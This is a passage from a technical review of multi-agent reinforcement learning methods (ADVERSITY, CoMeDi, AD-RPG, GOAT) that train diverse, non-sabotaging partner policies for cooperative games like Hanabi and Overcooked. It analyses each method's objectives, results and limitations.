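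The problem was much smaller in ordinary Hanabi. At level 5, standard OBL agents from separate runs scored 23.99 together, compared with 24.30 when both the policies and the belief models trained on a broader range of games. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculates beliefs exactly instead of learning them, but Hanabi has too many possible histories for that.

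The belief model is probably less reliable in ADVERSITY than in plain OBL, because the adversary learns to leave the repulser's conventions. The more successful its training is, the less its games resemble those the belief model learned from. Less than 1 per cent of exchanges are discarded, but that figure counts only failures to find a possible hand in ten attempts. It doesn't measure whether the model gives hands the right probabilities. Broader training might improve the model for histories that are rare under the repulser's policy, but there is no correct distribution over hands to learn when a history has zero probability under that policy.

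The adversary has a similar gap in its own training. In the real games that ADVERSITY trains on, the adversary makes every move, and the repulser supplies only single imagined replies. In a full game with the repulser, the adversary soon faces situations it has hardly practised, so some of its low scores may reflect brittleness.

Cui and colleagues found signs of this in plain OBL. When they added 3,200 recorded games by Rank Bot to an OBL agent's training, its score with Rank Bot rose from 14.47 to 15.66, and the number of games it ended by wasting the last life fell by about a quarter. Broader training removed some of the agent's worst failures even though it had never learned to sabotage games.

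### Turns, simulators and computing time

Both OBL and ADVERSITY assume that players take turns and that everyone sees each action. Without turns, OBL no longer guarantees a single answer. Suppose two players choose left or right at the same time and earn 1 if they match. There is no past to reinterpret, so OBL is the same as self-play and may settle on either left or right.

Hu and colleagues suggest putting simultaneous moves in an arbitrary order and hiding the first move until both players have acted. This restores the guarantee, but the players can end up coordinating no better than chance. In the matching game, the second player assumes that the first moved at random, so it considers left and right equally good and picks between them with equal probability. The first player then has no reason to prefer a side either, and the pair matches half the time, whereas any convention would let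 them match every time. Much of the coordination in Overcooked is of this type, such as two cooks choosing which side to pass on.

Unlike mixed-play, ADVERSITY also needs a simulator that can restart a game with a different hidden hand. This is simple for a card game but may be impractical elsewhere.

The researchers say the main limitation is the amount of computation required. Every adversary needs seven policies and their belief models, so the twelve adversaries required 84 trained policies. Each policy trained on 6,400 games in parallel, and the researchers couldn't run all the levels at once, so they split them into two batches. They suggest that repeated rounds could in theory produce a large pool of partners, but each of their adversaries differs from just one repulser.

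### Could it work when nothing is hidden?

Sarkar and colleagues argue that ADVERSITY would fail in Overcooked. The cooks can see the whole kitchen, so there is no hidden state to redraw to make a cross-play history look like self-play. Cross-play can also produce observations that self-play never does, such as a plate that the partner should have picked up but did not. Sarkar and colleagues did not run ADVERSITY in their games, and its developers tested it only in Hanabi.

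The token game can be checked by hand if the players take turns. Everything is visible, so reinterpreting the past changes nothing. The repulser shows x and always works.

If the other player has worked, the last player to act can earn the team 1 by working too. This reward counts positively with probability 1 − λ and negatively with probability λ, so working is worth 1 − 2λ on average, while spoiling is worth 0. Working is also worth 1 − 2λ to the player who acts before, since both the repulser and the adversary's own copy would reply by working. Working is therefore better as long as λ is below one half, whatever tokens the players have shown.

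So ADVERSITY can prevent handshake sabotage without any hidden information, because the tokens don't reveal who will make the next reply. The unfamiliar observations don't encourage sabotage either. If a plate sits untouched only in cross-play, training seldom reaches that situation and has little chance to reward failure there. The adversary may still respond badly, but from lack of practice. The same problem arises in Hanabi, where one convention may use a hint that another never gives, yet ADVERSITY's agents rarely played cards they knew to be unplayable.

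A more serious difficulty is that ADVERSITY would probably give cooks little reason to develop a new convention. The repulser steps in for one move at a time, and only the rewards in that exchange count negatively. In Hanabi, a clash can show up immediately, when the repulser misreads a hint and fails to play a good card. But two cooks who collide lose nothing until a delivery comes late, perhaps dozens of moves afterwards. That loss is part of the future value, which the adversary is trained to raise in both kinds of exchange. The adversary would therefore have some incentive to stay out of the repulser's way, which is the opposite of what the designer wants.

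Letting the repulser play longer would make the clash visible in the rewards, but would also give the adversary time to recognise the repulser's moves. Treating Overcooked's simultaneous moves as sequential would create a little hidden information, because neither cook sees the other's current move. That uncertainty lasts only until both have moved, which is too soon for most clashes to affect a delivery.

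Sarkar and colleagues are therefore probably right that ADVERSITY is a poor fit for Overcooked, although they don't show that sabotage would return. They accept that ADVERSITY is the stronger method in Hanabi, where conventions mainly convey information about hidden cards. They recommend CoMeDi for tasks in which a team has to divide the work or commit to a strategy.

### Human conventions that the levels miss

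Some players who would be good partners use conventions that OBL seems unable to find. Fukushima and Puphal compared OBL agents with people on hanab.live, a website whose players publish and teach a system of conventions. They used a measure from *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026), which subtracts the actual failure rate of plays from the rate expected on literal information alone. The gap was 1.57 percentage points at OBL level 1, 21.68 at level 5 and 26.16 for people.

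People and the higher-level agents were similar on common types of play. They differed most clearly on a convention called a finesse, in which a player hints about one card to tell the partner to play another. The records included 193 plays of a card that nobody had hinted, immediately after a colour hint about a different card. Based on literal information alone, 69.6 per cent of these plays would be expected to fail, but only 5.7 per cent did.

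Plays after a colour hint about a different card made up 2.64 per cent of human plays and 0.28 per cent of the level 5 agents' plays. The gap for these plays was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for the agents. Fukushima and Puphal found the same pattern in a second set of 1,858 human games, which Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) released in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*.

Fukushima and Puphal tentatively suggest that OBL may be unable to express a finesse because it interprets every hint as the move of a fixed lower-level policy. If a hint about one card never conveys information about another under that policy, there is no basis for interpreting it that way at the next level. The players they studied had learned a shared system, so casual players may rarely use finesses. They also tested plain OBL, not ADVERSITY. The adversaries that learned to signal with a discard show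 that repulsion can produce some indirect signals, but nobody has checked whether it produces finesses.

It is also unclear how much ADVERSITY's partners would help a generalist play with people. The researchers offer them mainly as a test suite and did not train a generalist with them. Dizdarević and colleagues provide a possible test with artificial stand-ins for human players, trained on more than 100,000 games and refined with reinforcement learning. But such a test could miss the conventions that matter here. When Fukushima and Puphal examined clones trained on human games, the clones kept the conventions people share with OBL agents but lost the distinctively human ones.

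## Requiring every partner to be a rational or plausible teammate

Mixed-play and ADVERSITY both make it harder for a policy to tell whether it is in self-play. Lauffer and colleagues argue that hiding the partner's identity isn't enough, because a policy can sabotage a game even when it has no partner identity to recognise. They require every generated partner to be rational, meaning that it plays as well as possible with at least one teammate. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead draws partners only from a model trained on recordings of cooperative play.

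### When a dominated action pays

The argument rests on the matrix game with a dominated action, D, which always earns the column player less than C. The column player's actions C, D and E earn 1, 0.9 and 0 if the row player picks A, and 0, −1 and 1 if the row player picks B.

Suppose a designer wants two conventions. The training objective is the sum of their self-play scores minus α times the sum of their two cross-play scores. Each cross-play score comes from pairing one convention's row player with the other's column player.

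| Conventions | Sum of self-play scores | Sum of cross-play scores | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, C) and (B, E) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (A, D) and (B, E) | 1.9 | −1 | 1.9 + α |

The dominated action becomes advantageous once α exceeds 0.1. Lauffer and colleagues use a weight of 0.25 in their experiments, and Sarkar and colleagues recommend 0.5 for CoMeDi.

Mixed-play offers little protection here. Each player moves only once, and in CoMeDi the switch to self-play never comes before the first move, so a mixed-play episode would have nothing left to record after it. If the switch could come earlier, the episode would be another game of self-play, counted with weight β. The honest pair's advantage in self-play would grow from 0.1 to 0.1(1 + β), and D would be better only if α exceeded that amount. With the recommended β = 1, the threshold is 0.2, well below α = 0.5. Preventing the change to D would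 require a β of at least 4.

CoMeDi might still avoid sabotage in this game, because it trains conventions one at a time. If it learns (A, C) first and then freezes it, the best second convention is (B, E), which involves no sabotage. Playing D helps the second convention only if (B, E) came first. Plain self-play would probably find (A, C) first, since row A averages 0.63 against a random column player and row B averages 0. But Lauffer and colleagues also describe a game with a fourth column, where each convention has its own dominated action, so the second convention can sabotage whichever one came first.

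They make the same criticism of ADVERSITY but never ran the method, although their experiments include small versions of Hanabi. The matrix game isn't a fair test of ADVERSITY, which assumes that players take turns. ADVERSITY also stops rewarding failure with the repulser in its last three levels, so nothing would then favour D over C. Because the matrix game has no earlier moves to interpret, those levels would amount to plain self-play. ADVERSITY would therefore be more likely to lose the second convention than to sabotage the game.

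### The rationality constraint

Lauffer and colleagues propose rationality-preserving policy optimisation. The designer can keep any objective, including low cross-play, but training may choose only policies that are a best response to at least one possible partner.

D fails the test because it always earns less than C. If the partner picks A with probability p, C earns p on average and D earns 0.9p − (1 − p), which is lower by at least 0.1. C and E both pass, since C is a best response when p is at least one half and E is when p is at most one half. Without D, the most diverse pair of good conventions is (A, C) and (B, E).

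A policy satisfies the constraint if it is a best response to some partner, even one the agent will never meet, so partners can still be incompatible with the agent without sabotaging the game. For example, a cook who circles anticlockwise is a best response to another cook who does the same. Many second-best conventions also satisfy the constraint. In Blind Bandits, a player whose partner is committed to the reward G cannot do better than to go for G, even if S is worth more.

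The constraint also makes a partner's failures more useful for training. Lauffer and colleagues illustrate this with a game where an adversary tries to lower a learner's score. The learner picks one of two rows. Two of the adversary's actions each succeed with one row and fail with the other, while a third loses a point whatever the learner does. Without the constraint, the adversary always picks the third action and the learner has nothing to learn. The constraint limits the adversary to the other two actions, so the learner learns to choose each row half the time, which guarantees an average score of at least 0.5 against any rational partner.

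### Steering a policy through its practice partner

Checking the constraint directly would mean searching through all possible partners for one that justifies the policy. Rational policy gradient (RPG) instead builds the constraint into training. It gives each policy the designer wants to keep, the base agent, its own practice partner, the manipulator. The base agent trains only to score well with its manipulator. The manipulator trains on the designer's objective, but can affect that objective only by changing what the base agent learns. This is a form of opponent shaping, which trains one agent to influence how another learns.

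One round of training works as follows:

1. Make a temporary copy of each base agent.
2. Let each copy play with its manipulator and take one or more training steps to raise their joint score. These steps are the lookahead.
3. Let the updated copies play with one another and calculate the designer's objective, such as high self-play and low cross-play.
4. Adjust each manipulator in the direction that would have improved the result of step 3. This requires calculating how a change in the manipulator would have altered the copies' training steps.
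5. Let each real base agent take one ordinary training step with its manipulator.

The designer discards the manipulators at the end. In the matrix game, a manipulator playing as the row player would improve the objective if it could get the column player to choose D, but D is not the best reply to any row. The manipulator can only teach the column player to choose C by playing A, or E by playing B.

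Longer lookahead makes training more stable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the players settled on choosing at random when the lookahead exceeded about eight steps, but kept cycling through the three actions when it was shorter.

Neural networks create another problem. A base agent practises with its manipulator but has to play with the other base agents when the designer's objective is calculated. A manipulator could lower cross-play just by keeping the base agent away from situations that arise with those other agents, which would leave it brittle. Lauffer and colleagues therefore have the base agents practise a little with each other, which they call partner-play regularisation. Each base agent then maximises

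(1 − ε) · J(base agent, manipulator) + ε · J(base agent, other base agents),

where ε is the weight on partner-play. They found that values from 0.05 to 0.1 worked better for finding diverse solutions and values from 0.1 to 0.2 for training robust agents. If ε is too large, the manipulators lose their influence. They set ε to zero in the matrix games, 0.15 in STORM, and 0.1 in Overcooked and Hanabi.

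### The handshake passes the test

In the token game, the constraint still allows the saboteur. The existing convention shows x and always works, while the saboteur shows y and spoils the game if its partner shows x. The saboteur earns 1, the highest possible score, when paired with a copy of itself, so it is a best response to that copy. It also still has a higher value under the designer's objective, 1, than a sincere newcomer, which has 1 − α.

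This case follows from Lauffer and colleagues' definition, though they do not discuss it. A best response only has to achieve the highest total score with some partner, and that score doesn't depend on how the policy reacts to a token that this partner never shows.

A handshake can satisfy the constraint even if it takes time. If a cook's partner refuses to work until someone has put a plate in an odd place, the cook's best action is to put it there. The constraint rules out actions that wouldn't be worthwhile with any partner, but it permits a pair of saboteurs if each one's demands make the other's rational.

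A stricter constraint could require a best response in every situation, even those the justifying partner never produces. But if both players always spoil after showing different tokens, neither can gain by working alone, so spoiling would still be a best response. To exclude the saboteur, the constraint would also have to assume that the partner might work after any pair of tokens. Working would then earn something on average, while spoiling would earn nothing.

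The training procedure is stricter than the definition. A manipulator can't teach a base agent to spoil in the token game, because spoiling never earns more than working. But the manipulator can always show y, so the base agent never practises responding to x. If the base agent then works only half the time when its partner shows x, its cross-play score with the existing convention falls to 0.5 because it is brittle, not because it is sabotaging.

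In STORM, Overcooked and Hanabi, Lauffer and colleagues also add a small reward for unpredictable actions (entropy regularisation). This would make an x appear occasionally during practice. But the manipulator could spoil most of those rounds, so the base agent would gain little by working.

Partner-play closes the gap more reliably than the rationality constraint, which cannot close it in the token game. When the base agent has shown y and the other base agent has shown x, working raises its training score through the partner-play term. If the manipulator never shows x, there is no opposing incentive, so training favours working however small ε is.

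Partner-play has a different effect in the matrix game, where the players must commit before seeing anything. Suppose a row player's manipulator chooses C and the other convention's column player chooses E. Row A then earns 1 − ε and row B earns ε, so as long as ε is below one half, the row player keeps playing A and the two conventions remain incompatible.

This suggests that the method can preserve incompatibility when a player has to act before it learns anything about its partner, because the manipulator then decides the action. If the player can observe its partner first, partner-play teaches it to adapt. The same training that stops a cook from blocking an outsider would also teach an anticlockwise cook to step aside for a clockwise one.

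A manipulator might still teach harmful habits in a richer game. For example, it could cook alone and do best when the other cook stays out of its way beside the plate dispenser. Standing there would be a rational response to that manipulator, even though it would ruin the game with almost any other partner. Partner-play would discourage the habit, but with a much smaller weight.

### STORM and Cramped Room

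Lauffer and colleagues combine RPG with cross-play minimisation and call the result AD-RPG. In STORM, the coin-matching game, the manipulators began leading each base agent to a different colour after about 10,000 training episodes. The mismatched agents that went back for a matching coin came from this experiment, and their behaviour fits the analysis of partner-play. These agents had to commit to a colour early, but they could still adapt once they saw what their partner had collected.

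CoMeDi's agents did not adjust in this way in the same game, and their cross-play reward quickly fell to zero. In Cramped Room, CoMeDi did barely better than direct cross-play minimisation.

| Method | Self-play reward | Cross-play reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cross-play minimisation | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| AD-RPG | 240 | 240 |

Recordings showed CoMeDi's agents blocking the plate dispenser in cross-play, just as the unprotected agents did. Mixed-play evidently failed to prevent sabotage in this experiment.

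Lauffer and colleagues think that dominated actions like those in their matrix games may explain the failure, but the scores are evidence against this. A cook who blocked the dispenser in every game could hardly score 220 with its own partner, so the blocking must depend on what the cook observes. Perhaps the mixed-play weight was too low to discourage sabotage. Blocking may also lose few points when the cook's own partner comes back, because the cook only has to step away from the dispenser.

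These explanations are hard to choose between because Lauffer and colleagues don't report the mixed-play weight they used for CoMeDi, or whether the mixed-play score came close to half the self-play score, as the tuning advice recommends. Sarkar and colleagues trained their own Cramped Room conventions with a weight of 1 and reported self-play averages of 5.0 to 5.88 dishes, but not how those conventions scored when paired with one another. The experiment is evidence against CoMeDi as Lauffer and colleagues configured it, but doesn't show that a better-tuned version would also fail.

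### Two explanations for 240 out of 240

AD-RPG's two Cramped Room policies play as well with each other as with their own partners. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen contains very little genuine diversity, and that only sabotage can therefore bring cross-play scores close to zero. They cite one of their earlier studies, which found that Overcooked requires only trivial coordination.

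Other results partly support them. Gessler and colleagues' ordinary self-play agents had little trouble playing with agents from other runs in this kitchen. Sarkar and colleagues considered the layout less dependent on conventions than Coordination Ring.

But the anticlockwise cook that Lauffer and colleagues found in the same kitchen earned only 4.6 with a clockwise partner. So there are at least two reasonable ways to move around this kitchen, and they clash badly if neither cook adapts.

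AD-RPG's objective should have favoured such a clash. With a cross-play weight of 0.25, two interchangeable conventions that each score 240 have a combined value of 480 − 0.25 × 480 = 360. A clockwise and an anticlockwise convention that each scored 240 in self-play and 4.6 together would have a combined value of about 478. Their value would still exceed 360 if the anticlockwise convention scored only a little over 120 in self-play. Lauffer and colleagues don't report how well the anticlockwise cook did with its own partner, but a score below half the clockwise cook's would be surprising.

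Either AD-RPG failed to find the anticlockwise convention, or it found two conventions and the cooks learned to accommodate each other through partner-play. The second explanation is plausible because cooks can see which way their partner is moving and because ε was 0.1, at the upper end of the range recommended for diversity. Recordings of each policy with its own partner might help show which explanation is right. If one pair circled clockwise and the other anticlockwise, the policies would have learned different conventions and also how to give way. Repeating the experiment with a smaller ε would also be a useful check.

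The first explanation is also plausible, because a related experiment shows that RPG can miss rational partners. Lauffer and colleagues used a version of STORM in which agents couldn't see their partner's position. They ran two searches for rational partners that would do badly with agents trained in seven ways. One search looked only for partners that lowered the agent's score. The other maximised regret by looking for partners that did badly with the agent but well with a second learner. Sabotage ruined training in the three adversarial methods without RPG, and the table below shows the other four methods.

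| Training of the agent | Score in training | After the search for a low score | After the search for high regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| AD-RPG | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial training with RPG | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret-based training with RPG | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The search for a low score found almost no weakness in the self-play agent, but the search for high regret brought its score down to 0.16. A single failed search is therefore poor evidence that no incompatible partner exists.

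AD-RPG's agent was barely more robust than the self-play agent in this test, whereas regret-based training produced an agent that lost little. Hiding the partner's position may disadvantage AD-RPG, since its agents do well by adapting to their partner's actions.

People's play in Cramped Room also varied, though their styles may not have clashed. Sarkar and colleagues matched each participant to the generated convention that their play most often resembled, and 16 of the 25 matched the fifth convention, eight the second and one the sixth. The classifier measured resemblance, not compatibility, so participants matched to different conventions can still work well with the same partner.

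Two policies with a cross-play score of 240 make a poor set of practice partners. The expected gain from adding the second depends on the gap between its self-play and cross-play scores, which is zero here. The policies might still be good final agents, since they play so well together.

### Robustness and its price

Lauffer and colleagues mostly use AD-RPG to train the final agents directly, not to prepare a population for a separate generalist. They ran the method five times with two policies per run, then paired the resulting agents with others from self-play and direct cross-play minimisation. In Cramped Room and Forced Coordination, the AD-RPG agents worked almost perfectly with every partner. Two groups of self-play agents, trained with different entropy settings, could not work together at all in Forced Coordination because each expected its partner to pass onions in a particular way.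 When AD-RPG agents picked up the onions, they adapted to any way of passing them.

In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, AD-RPG agents from separate runs also worked together much better than self-play agents did. The advantage was less clear in Hanabi with three or four colours, where self-play with a larger entropy reward also did well. Lauffer and colleagues suspect that the reward led different runs to similar strategies, or that the smaller game and policies without memory allowed fewer specialised strategies. They did not test the agents with people, so it is unknown whether AD-RPG would beat a generalist trained with CoMeDi's partners in a user study.

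In these experiments, cross-play minimisation took about twice as long to train as self-play, and adding the manipulators tripled that, to about six times as long as self-play. Training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. The estimates of how a manipulator affects another agent's learning are also noisy, so training needs large batches of games.

The manipulators often have to learn much faster than the base agents to have enough influence. In STORM, their learning rate was 80 times as high. Lauffer and colleagues also used a fairly simple learning algorithm instead of PPO, a standard method for training such agents, because PPO limits the size of each policy change, which might interfere with the manipulators' calculations.

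There is no proof that RPG converges to rational policies. The constraint describes the intended solution, but a trained network may not satisfy it. The evidence that AD-RPG's agents don't sabotage games therefore comes from their scores and recordings, as it does for the other methods.

### Searching among plausible partners

Chaudhary and colleagues avoid the question of which partners are rational. Their method, GOAT (Generative Online Adversarial Training), first records 100,000 games within a population of simulated cooks, produced by a method that encourages varied actions but doesn't reward failure in cross-play. A generative model then learns to imitate the recorded play. One part of the model compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers that describe a style of play. The other part, the decoder, predicts the cook's next action from these numbers and the game so far. Giving the decoder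 different numbers produces a different partner.

The researchers then freeze the decoder and train two other networks. The cooperator is the agent they want to keep, and it learns to score well with each generated partner. The adversary chooses the 16 numbers. It tries to maximise

J(partner, partner) − J(partner, cooperator),

which Chaudhary and colleagues call regret. As the cooperator improves with one style of partner, the regret falls and the adversary moves on to another. A penalty and fixed limits keep the adversary's choices within the region that the model has learned.

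The formula is the same as cross-play minimisation with α = 1, so it offers no protection against handshakes. The saboteur in the token game would have a regret of 1, the largest possible value. GOAT relies on the frozen decoder to keep such partners out, since the adversary can select from behaviours the decoder already produces but can't train it to use a handshake.

Regret does help exclude partners that fail with everyone. The researchers tested a version of GOAT whose adversary lowered the cooperator's score regardless of how well the partner did with its own copy. This adversary kept returning to a small region of the model that produced weak partners, including one that stood still in a corner. A partner like that earns nothing with its own copy, so it has no positive regret. In Multi-Strategy Counter, a kitchen where players can make tomato or onion soup, the cooperator trained with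 regret did better with an imitation of human play.

The motionless cook also shows that a decoder trained on cooperative games can still produce partners that don't cooperate. Chaudhary and colleagues describe the frozen model as incapable of sabotage or handshakes, but they don't count sabotage or compare it with a model that the adversary can change. Their argument depends on the recordings, which come from a population that was never rewarded for failing with outsiders. Such a population has no incentive to develop passwords, so a model that imitates it should have few to copy. If the recordings came from unprotected cross-play minimisation, the decoder could learn sabotage too.

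The regret formula can also assign no regret to useful partners. A cook who only fetches onions earns nothing when paired with a copy of itself, because neither fetches a plate. This partner would therefore produce no regret for the adversary, even if a good teammate could easily do the rest of the work. Comparing the cooperator with a best response would avoid this, but would require training a best response alongside each partner, as Wang and colleagues' ROTATE does.

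Chaudhary and colleagues tested GOAT with 40 people, who each played six rounds, each with a different agent. In Multi-Strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38 per cent higher than GAMMA, an earlier method that draws partners at random from the same kind of generative model. This comparison is a fairly direct test of the adversary, because the two methods differ mainly in how they choose partners. GOAT also outscored CoMeDi and the three other comparison methods there.

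The adversary helped in the other kitchen but made no clear difference in Counter Circuit. GOAT beat CoMeDi there, but didn't differ significantly from GAMMA or from an agent trained directly with the simulated population. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three were already close to the best possible score.

The reported significance levels deserve some caution. The p-value for the comparison with CoMeDi in Multi-Strategy Counter is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which is hard to explain with only 40 participants. The test may have treated many observations from the same person as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

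GOAT also takes a lot of computation, though not an unusual amount. Training one cooperator took about a day, and the main experiments took roughly 3,600 GPU-hours. Each round of training needs two sets of games, one where the partner plays with a copy of itself and one where it plays with the cooperator.

A larger limitation is that the method depends on its recordings. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the generative model needs enough data to learn a range of behaviour instead of memorising a few examples. In a small matrix game, they had only eight policies, generated by CoMeDi, and had to create extra data by pairing row and column players from different policies. GOAT then found every solution and concentrated on those with higher rewards. They count this as an advantage over CoMeDi, which gave similar weight to all but the best solution. However, CoMeDi's more even spread could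 better prepare an agent for people who habitually play second-best solutions.

The model can blend recorded styles into new ones, but it has little basis for producing a convention absent from the recordings. Blind Bandits would be difficult, because a decoder trained on a population that had settled on S would probably never produce a partner that goes for G.

The restriction also partly restores p(new), the likelihood of meeting a partner, which cross-play minimisation leaves out. The penalty on the adversary favours styles that are common in the recordings over those at the edge of what the model has learned. How closely this matches the likelihood of meeting a real partner depends on who played the recorded games, and in the Overcooked experiments all of the recorded cooks were simulated.
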